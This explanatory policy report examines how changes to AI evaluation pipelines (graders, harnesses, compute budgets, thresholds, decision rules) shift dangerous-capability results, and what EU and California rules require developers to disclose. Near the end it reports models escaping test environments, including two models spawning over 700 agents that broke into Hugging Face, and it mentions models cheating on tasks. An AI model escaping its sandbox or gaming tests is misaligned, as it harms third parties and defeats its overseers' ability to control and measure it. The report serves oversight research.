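# Which changes to AI evaluation pipelines should require external notice or approval

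## What is an AI evaluation pipeline, and what can change in it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. An evaluation pipeline is everything used to get from a question about such a risk to a decision about a model: the tasks, the effort to draw out the model's best work, the software around the model, the grading, the score that counts as dangerous, and the rule for what happens at that score. Developers mostly build and run these pipelines themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the models' evaluations in-house. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes much the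 same arrangement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Evaluation results matter because the leading developers have safety frameworks, documents on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. A developer can change such a conclusion by revising the test, without changing the model. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has pointed out that calling a model safer than its predecessor only means that it did better on tests someone built.

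A hypothetical developer tests its models on 200 cyberattack tasks, each of which requires breaking into a practice system. The developer has set a threshold of 50%, so a model that solves at least 100 tasks needs additional safeguards before release. Its current model, M1, solves 92 tasks (46%), eight short of the threshold, so the developer releases it without those safeguards.

### From a risk to a decision

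Every pipeline starts from a **risk scenario**, an account of who might do what harm with the model's help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers work out these scenarios with experts and then build tests to fit them. A realistic change would be a different attacker. If the invented developer shifts its focus from a lone amateur to a criminal group with its own programmers, the 200 tasks may no longer test the relevant risk, even though the tasks haven't changed.

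The **task set** stands in for the scenario. Developers revise it often because once the best models solve nearly every task, the test is saturated and no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two cyber tests that the company retired for this reason. In January, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

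Someone then chooses the **model version** to test. Developers save snapshots during training, and some also keep a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards of the released one. Ordinary scoring counts a refusal as a failure, so a model that refuses dangerous tasks can look less able than it is. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, though it ran other biology tests on the final model. If the invented developer switched from a helpful-only M1 to the release version, the score would probably fall without any drop in underlying ability. The choice of snapshot also matters. Epoch AI, a research group, traced part of a public disagreement about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to tests on an early version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

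**Elicitation** means trying to draw out the most a model can do, using prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) and computing time. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker in the scenario. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes tiers of elicitation. The tier for a basic attacker uses jailbreak prompts, which trick a model into doing things it would normally refuse to do. The tier for an expert uses fine-tuning and systematic work on prompts. The evaluator would choose the tier in advance. A developer in a hurry might skip the fine-tuning, which would change the method even if every task stayed the same.

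The **harness** is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools during the test and records its actions. An upgrade might let the model condense its notes when a long task fills its working memory. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that a model tested without this feature can look weaker than it is.

The **computing budget** is the number of attempts, hours and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that the evaluator allows. If the evaluator saves money by cutting the token limit per task to a tenth, M1 will probably solve fewer tasks. OpenAI notes that if performance is still rising with more budget, a score describes performance under that budget and not the most the model can do.

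A **grader** decides which answers count as correct. It may be a person, a program or another AI model (an AI judge). For the Astra assessment, OpenAI changed the grader of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in browser engines. The public version could not reliably trace a flaw to its cause, so OpenAI added an AI agent that audits the model's work. This was probably an improvement, but an AI judge also makes its own errors.

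**Scoring and statistics** turn graded answers into a number. The evaluator has to decide, for instance, whether to count a single attempt or the best of four, and how to count refusals. On one OpenAI biology test with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if refusals count as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure. If a developer switched to the lower one, the same answers would fall below the threshold instead of above it.

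The **threshold** is the score or finding at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI chose provisional thresholds for three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which one developer reserves the right to "adjust the alert threshold" if progress erodes its safety margin, which would presumably make the test stricter. The invented developer could make its test less strict by raising the threshold from 50% to 60% on expert advice.

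A **decision rule** connects the score to an action, and it can change even if the threshold doesn't. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of a larger pool, M1's score of 46% has a margin of error of about 7 points, or a range of 39% to 53%. M1 is below the 50% threshold if the developer compares the score itself, but above it if the developer compares the top of the range. Applying a decision rule can also require judgment. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

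The last stage is the **report**, usually a system card, which is the document a developer publishes with a model. A developer can change the report by omitting information it used to include, such as the token budget, or by correcting an error. For example, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because the original runs were misconfigured.

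### Model, method and framework

When a new model scores differently from the last one, the evaluation may have changed too. OpenAI warns that the safety scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

The invented developer could train a successor to M1 that solves 104 tasks on the unchanged test, which would be a change to the model. M1 itself could also solve 104 tasks after a harness upgrade. It would be as dangerous as before, but the developer would know more about it. A change to the safety framework alters how the developer uses the scores, and it can be made without rewriting any task or grader. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's framework of February 2026 puts less weight on thresholds that rule a capability in or out, and more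 on an overall assessment of risk.

Thresholds can be set partly in a developer's framework and partly in its evaluation methods. OpenAI's framework defines the Critical level in words. A model can reach it, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The numerical thresholds on the company's biology tests are only "indicative", and it sets them separately for each test. A developer can therefore change the threshold it applies in practice without amending its framework, and a rule that covers only framework amendments would not cover that change.

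A bridging study separates the effect of a change in method from that of a change in model by running the old and new methods on the same models. METR did this when it changed both its task set and its testing software. It re-estimated 14 models under the new set-up, and ran five models on the old tasks in both kinds of software to isolate the effect of the software change. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. METR left out 19 of the 33 models it had previously measured, in some cases because the model was no longer publicly available. A developer can still test its own old models if it keeps them in a usable state.

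### What a developer could owe to outsiders

A developer could have any of four duties when it changes an evaluation method. The lightest is to keep a record of what it changed, when and why, along with the old version; it need not tell anyone. Later notice means telling an outside body after making the change, and prior notice means telling it before. With prior notice, the developer may go ahead even if the outside body never answers, whereas an approval requirement means it must wait until the body agrees.

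The invented developer can correct a typo in one of its 200 tasks and surely need only record the change. But if it wanted to raise the threshold to 60% in the week before a release, most people would want it to tell someone outside the company first.

A notice can only be as good as the records behind it, and published records are thin. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing, and the gap was widest in developers' own reports. Developers may well keep better records internally, but outsiders have no way to know. OpenAI's Astra card does include a dated change log, which gives the general public useful later notice, but no particular body is responsible for reading it.

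### Which changes are material, and who decides

To avoid requiring notice for trivial edits such as typo corrections, a rule needs to define a material change, meaning one large enough, by a stated test, to require external notice or approval. Some changes are easy to classify. For example, in the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" and explained that the underlying evaluation had stayed the same. It also merged two other categories, "hate" and "harassment". That change is less obviously trivial, because a combined score can hide a decline in one of its parts.

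The stated test could be based on the size of the effect, so that a change is material if it moves the same model's score by, say, five points. Or it could be based on the consequence, so that a change is material if it moves any model across a threshold. A new grader that raises M1's score from 46% to 50% has too small an effect for the five-point test, yet it reverses the decision about M1. If M1 had scored 20%, a ten-point shift would have met the five-point test without changing the decision. Both versions also require the developer to measure the effect by running a bridging study before anyone knows whether the duty applies. A rule could avoid this by going by the kind of change, so that any new grader counts, but it would also cover many harmless ones.

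A rule must also specify whether the developer, an independent evaluator or a regulator decides if a change is material. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory work with viruses, to support newer models' settings, and judged the new version to be on a par with the old. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so their order flipped. Anthropic did not regard the differences as meaningful, which seems fair because all four scores are far above 0.221, the expert average it uses as its benchmark. But three or four points is also about the gap between M1 and its threshold, where the same judgment by the company could determine whether a model needs more safeguards. If the developer alone decides what is material, outsiders hear only about the changes it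 already considers important.

### Why not leave it to the developer, and why not freeze the tests?

The developer has a conflict of interest because it maintains the test, and a score below the threshold lets it release the model earlier and with fewer costly safeguards.

This can happen without bad faith. Suppose M1's successor solves 104 tasks, and the surprised staff check the successes and remove six in which the model cheated. The score drops to 98, or 49%. Nobody checks the 96 failures for missing files or a wrong answer key, which make a model look weaker than it is. Every correction was right, but the result is still biased because the staff would not have looked for errors if the result had been good. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the teams that assess a model and those that develop it. That should help, but both teams still work for the same company.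 Using outside evaluators does not fully solve the problem either. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

The opposing worry is that outside control would keep bad tests in use. Evaluation methods are still immature, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. When METR released its enlarged task set, it acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the newest models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws had appeared in the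 model's training data. The company then built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 and published the results at the start of September. Even a three-month approval process would have left OpenAI judging Astra by a test it had good reason to distrust.

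## How far can a change of method move a safety result?

The decision about M1's safeguards depends on eight tasks, or 4 percentage points. In 2026 several research groups held a model or a set of answers fixed, changed part of the test, and measured how far the result moved. Nearly every kind of change they tried moved at least one result by more than 4 points.

### The grader

The largest effect comes from a study of AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's note from a consultation. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. An AI model listed possible errors in the notes, and AI judges checked each one against the transcript. For a sample of 1,295 possible errors, the researchers ran the same judge under two instructions, with the same evidence and settings. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there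 was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor. The judge confirmed 121 errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

These instructions are close to opposite extremes, so an ordinary edit to a judge's prompt would probably have a much smaller effect. It is also hard to say which count was more accurate, because there was no answer key. Two clinicians reviewed 13 errors that the judges had rated important but rejected, and considered all 13 genuine. This suggests the strict standard was too strict, but 13 cases is a small sample. A developer makes a similar choice when it tells an AI judge whether to count a partly correct answer about growing a pathogen as a success.

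Changing the judge's underlying model had a smaller but still large effect. Under the strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 confirmed 9.3% of the sample and GPT-5.5 confirmed 17.8%. GPT-5.5 found at least one error in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.

Replacing human graders with an AI judge can also reverse a comparison. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models (models anyone can download) as judges of German hospital documents. In one test, the judge chose the better of two discharge summaries. Even a judge that the researchers picked for its agreement with experts chose a different winner from the expert panel in 41.7% of comparisons, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 26.9% to 58.4%. The disagreement was partly systematic, since the experts preferred the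 human-written summary 84.6% of the time and the judge only 66.3%. Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed between 17% and 34% of the judges' choices, depending on the model.

More detailed instructions did not reliably help. In a separate test, where judges looked for errors in patient letters, adding detailed rules to the prompt raised the share of errors caught by 7.5 to 10.2 percentage points for four judges but lowered it by 9.8 points for another. A developer that switches judges can't assume that a prompt that helped the old judge will help the new one.

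If the invented developer rents its judge from another company and doesn't fix the version, its test could change without the developer choosing to change it or even knowing. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that a vendor's update to the underlying model creates a new version of the judge even if the product keeps its name. They recommend fixing the judge's whole configuration before testing, including the model version, prompts, example answers and the rule for combining scores.

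### Prompts and scoring rules

Evidence on the wording of test questions is thinner. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took 1,188 items from public safety tests on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting, then scored 18 models' responses, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. When they counted each item's worst response instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

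Part of this fall is arithmetic, since the worst of several responses can't be better than their average. But the size of the fall also reflects how much a model's behaviour varies when the same request is worded differently or put in a different setting. A developer that tests only one wording could get a result from anywhere in that range. However, a human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm, so some of the variation probably comes from items that had become different questions.

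Statistical choices can change a safety result even when the model's responses stay the same. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. It also found that the results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices as models solved more of its tasks. This complicates safety decisions, because the newest models are the ones developers are deciding whether to release.

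### Harness, computing budget and infrastructure

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing computer commands. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on it in two harnesses. The model scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline harness. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed 32 times as long for each task. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. So Codex mainly made the models faster, and the effect of changing the harness depended on the time limit. A developer that measures a harness upgrade under generous time limits and then tightens them could get a much larger effect than it reported.

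The computing budget can matter a great deal or hardly at all. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
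|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models differ widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gain also depends on the starting budget. The gain on TerminalBench is small here because its usual budget is already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million.

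The number of answers a model may submit is another part of the budget. Letting models try again raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points across the five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 9.3 points without feedback on whether the answer was right, and 25.2 points with it. Hacking tests often give this feedback, because the attacker can see whether the break-in worked.

AISI also estimated how long a cyberattack task the best current models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a developer that keeps its budget fixed may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

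In earlier work with Irregular, an AI security company, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that such a shift could move a model past a capability threshold. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so it would be hard to defend a much smaller limit by arguing that real attackers couldn't afford more.

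Even the computers that run a test can change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench under six settings for memory and processing power, with the same harness and tasks. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on the score. Beyond that, the model could solve some tasks in ways that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

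Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the test set-ups match. It has also noticed scores varying with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it hasn't measured that effect. If moving M1's tests to cheaper machines had a 6-point effect, that would exceed M1's distance from its threshold, yet the engineer who moved them might not think of this as changing a safety evaluation.

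### Corrected and replaced tasks

Repairing a test can also change its scores, as Terminal-Bench shows. Its 89 tasks had gone through human review, an AI audit and attempts to cheat before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found 28 that needed repair. In one, the grading program required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions never mentioned. The researchers ran 19 agents, each a combination of model and harness, on the original and repaired tests. Scores moved by up to 12 points, mostly upwards, although the two weakest agents did slightly worse on the repaired test. Well over half of the total change on the repaired tasks came from five tasks whose old grading had rejected valid solutions.

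No agent moved more than three places in the ranking. This is reassuring for someone choosing the best coding agent, but much less so for someone applying a safety threshold, which depends on the score itself. If every model gained 10 points, the ranking would stay the same, but several models might cross the threshold. Repairs can also be frequent. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which reset the time and memory limits, fixed more tasks and removed those that had become too easy.

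Changing the tasks in an evaluation can raise one model's score and lower another's. When METR enlarged and revised its task set in January, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for an older version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Random variation between runs and new testing software contributed to these changes, but the opposite shifts still rule out a simple conversion from old scores to new ones. The estimated pace of progress since 2023 also increased, with time horizons doubling every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with every 165 days on the old ones.

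### Why a materiality test needs paired runs

Suppose the invented developer gives M1 a larger computing budget and runs the test again. M1 now solves 106 tasks instead of 92, or 53% instead of 46%, which crosses the threshold. But a model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so the developer has to work out whether the gain came from the larger budget or from chance.

It could treat the two results as independent samples of 200 tasks each. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, would then be about 5 points for the difference between them:

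√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 200) ≈ 0.050

The 7-point gain is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the developer could report that the new budget made no statistically significant difference.

That calculation ignores the fact that M1 attempted the same 200 tasks both times. Pairing the results by task gives a clearer picture:

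| | Solved with larger budget | Failed with larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with old budget** | 86 | 6 |
| **Failed with old budget** | 20 | 88 |

M1 gained 20 tasks and lost 6. The other 174 came out the same way both times, so they don't help to show which budget is better. The standard error of the net gain of 14 tasks is:

√(20 + 6 − 14² / 200) ≈ 5.0 tasks

The standard error is now 2.5 points, so the same 7-point gain is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, so the developer should conclude that the budget probably made the difference.

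The calculation for independent samples has a larger error because it allows for one sample having easier tasks than the other. That uncertainty matters for predicting how M1 would do on new tasks, but not for measuring the effect of the budget if both runs use the same tasks.

When METR moved to new testing software, it paired the results by task and found that two of the five models it had run in both the old and new software, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher in the old one. METR noted that the margins of error on its estimates are too wide for judging a change of software on the same tasks, because they allow for drawing different tasks.

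Whether a developer tests the old and new methods on the same tasks affects how often a rule about material changes raises false alarms or misses real effects. Under the five-point test of materiality, if the developer ran the methods on separate samples of 200 tasks each, a change with no effect would appear to move the score by 5 points or more about a third of the time. If it ran both on the same 200 tasks and 26 results flipped by chance, this would happen less than one time in ten. A developer that wanted to avoid giving notice could also use the wider margins of error from separate samples to dismiss a real effect as noise.

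Even a paired comparison can be inconclusive. If M1 gained 17 tasks and lost 9, it would just reach its threshold, but the net gain would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The change could still be material even though the gain isn't statistically significant. The developer should run each method several times to get a more precise estimate. If the result remains uncertain, the possibility that the change reverses the decision is worth reporting.

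A small net change can also hide many individual ones. In the scribe audit, Fox and colleagues compared a single strict judge with a panel that added a second judge and a tie-breaker. The panel reversed 63 of the single judge's verdicts, confirming 38 errors that the judge had rejected and rejecting 25 that the judge had confirmed. Yet the overall rate rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. In a test of dangerous capabilities, someone would want to look at the answers whose verdicts changed.

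The simple calculation for M1 assumes the tasks are independent. If 12 of the 20 gains came from tasks that all use the same trick, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 12. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, follows the advice to treat an evaluation as an experiment, which means pairing results, allowing for groups of related tasks, and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect an effect. Alternating the old and new methods over the same days would also be sensible, since a busy server could otherwise make one look worse.

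How easily a developer can pair results depends on what it changes. If it changes the grader, it can regrade the model's saved answers. If it changes the harness or computing budget, it has to run the model again on the same tasks. If it replaces tasks, it can pair results only on those that appear in both versions, and for the rest it has to compare how several models do on the old and new sets. To separate the effects of any of these changes from those of a new training run, the developer also needs the old model ("How can a boundary hold when the model changes with every training run?").

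### Would these effects carry over to dangerous capabilities?

The evidence is strongest for changes to the computing budget. It covers many models and several kinds of task, and AISI's cyber tests are close to what a developer would use to assess a real threat. The evidence on corrected tasks is also fairly good, because the Terminal-Bench researchers ran 19 agents on both the original and corrected versions, but the tasks were ordinary computer work. The harness results come from a handful of models, and the infrastructure results come mostly from one company's experiments with its own models.

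The experiments on graders are well controlled, but they use clinical documents. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that extending a result to a new task, system or setting needs its own evidence, even if the old and new cases seem to share a subject. A change of instruction may affect an AI judge of medical notes and an AI judge of virology answers differently, even though both assess technical text.

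Rewording a grader's instructions probably changes scores more when the grader has more room for judgment. A program can check whether M1 broke into the practice system, so rewording the instructions is unlikely to move M1's score by 70 points. Biology tests that ask for a written plan are more like the scribe audit, because the grader has to decide how serious a gap or mistake is. Fox and colleagues found that even under the strict instruction, the judges confirmed 32.2% of the possible dosage errors but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A judge can easily check a dose against a transcript, but has to decide whether a missing fact was important enough to include.

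There is little evidence on how much prompt wording affects the results of dangerous-capability tests. Emmerson and colleagues used items about dangerous subjects, but they mainly measured whether models behaved safely rather than whether they were capable of the harmful task. None of these studies measured how much fine-tuning adds to a dangerous-capability score, although a capable attacker might well use it. Anyone with the old scores can calculate which results a change to a threshold or decision rule would reverse, so those changes need no such experiment.

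A larger token budget may affect results differently across dangerous subjects. AISI cautions that its cyber results may not generalise to other fields, and scores on the medical benchmark in McFadyen and colleagues' study barely changed with extra tokens. A tenfold increase in budget might lift M1 well past its cyber threshold but barely change its score on a virology questionnaire, so the developer would have to measure the effect on each test separately.

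## What do AI laws and developers' own policies require today?

A new grader or a larger token budget can move a result by more than the eight tasks that separate M1 from its threshold. Under present rules, outsiders usually hear about such a change only if it appears in the developer's safety framework or its report on a particular model. The European Union has the most detailed rules. California's are lighter, and a bill in the US Congress would go further than California's in some respects. None of the three requires a developer to get outside consent before changing a test.

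### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act sets out these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 adds the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't listed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

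The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires each signatory to write two documents and keep them up to date. The Framework describes at a high level how the company assesses and reduces risk, including its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. The Model Report explains why the company considered a particular model safe enough to release.

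Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, each update to the Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the company changed the text. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of the update being "confirmed". The Code's glossary defines a confirmed update as one that has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company sets out those procedures in its own Framework, so approval is internal and the AI Office receives notice afterwards.

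Suppose the invented developer has signed the Code and its Framework states the 50% threshold. Its board could raise the figure to 60% on a Monday and the company could release a new model on Tuesday. The AI Office might not receive the new Framework until the following Monday. On the day of release, the Office should receive the company's reasons for releasing the model, but it would have no time to object to the new threshold. The Code requires a company to confirm its first Framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but Measure 1.3 contains no similar requirement for updates.

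The Framework need not mention a test score. The Code requires companies to define risk tiers that are "measurable" and based on what a model can do. A tier could read "able to break into well-defended systems without human help", while the 50% figure appears only in an internal test plan. Raising the figure would then leave the Framework unchanged, so Measure 1.4 would not apply.

The AI Office learns about changes to the tests themselves mostly through the Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the company to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The company must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored the tests, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores with human performance where possible, and across model versions and test settings. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five randomly chosen samples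 of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

This is much more than most system cards contain. An official with full descriptions of M1's test and its successor's could compare them and notice a new grader or a smaller token budget. But the official would have to find the differences, because the measures on a Model Report's contents don't explicitly require a list of what has changed since the previous model's tests. They don't require a bridging study either. A company must provide a changelog only when it updates an existing report.

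#### When a company must update a Model Report

Measure 7.6 requires an update if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". One of the examples, which directly concerns evaluation, covers developments that materially undermine the external validity of the tests (how well the results predict behaviour outside the test), materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods, or suggest for some other reason that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

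If an outside research group discovers a much better way to elicit hacking ability, the Code may require the invented developer to revisit M1's report even though the developer has changed nothing. The Code also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so a company can't avoid paperwork by freezing its tests.

However, this duty applies only when a change undermines the case for releasing the model. If a better harness raises M1's score from 92 solved tasks to 104, the case for releasing M1 without extra safeguards no longer holds, and the developer has to update the report. If a stricter grader lowers the score from 92 to 80, that case looks stronger, so the developer can wait until the next report, even though outsiders would most want to check changes that make a model look safer.

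The deadlines are also looser for changes of method than for changes to the model. A company that deliberately alters a model must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the altered model on the market. If the problem is with the test, the company should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Under Measure 7.7, it then has five business days after it confirms the update to send it to the AI Office.

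A company must update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and uses haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed. A change to the evaluation method does not by itself cancel any of these exceptions.

For a new model, the company normally provides the report by the day of release. The AI Office can allow it to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company supplies an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any updates on the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the Measure 7.3 material on how the company ran and scored its tests, so the AI Office could have the company's conclusion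 but not its methods for about three weeks after release.

Most other pipeline changes fall under the Code's record-keeping rules. Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model's release, and to provide it on request. The signatory must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment. If the invented developer changed its AI judge, it should therefore have a record of the change, which the AI Office could ask to see, though it would first need a reason to ask.

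### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its first move was to ask leading developers for information about their safety practices, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August and adds that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. That channel may matter here because employees would know about a change of grader that outsiders wouldn't see.

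The European Commission's requests to companies covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Because the Office would choose its own method, its evaluation would be a stronger check on the developer's test than a changelog.

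On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. In one case, two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. Her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations were possible but that requests for information always come first.

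Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office has asked two companies new questions, including how they have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents. That question is close to asking for a list of changes to the evaluation pipeline, but the AI Office asked it only after the incidents, and only of those two companies.

The episode also shows that the rules are much firmer for incidents than for evaluation methods. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows its model was involved. That deadline applies if a fault in a test harness lets a model reach the internet and the model breaks into another company's systems. The developer has a "reasonable" time to update its report, however, if a fault in the grader hides the model's ability to do this.

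Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. This is a fair criticism of the Model Report, because five random samples per test would let an official spot a badly broken grader but would rarely reveal a change that moves a score by 4 points.

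### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds and uses third parties, and what leads it to update the framework.

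A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. The public is therefore notified after the change. The section does not define "material", so in practice the developer is the first to judge whether a modification qualifies. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year.

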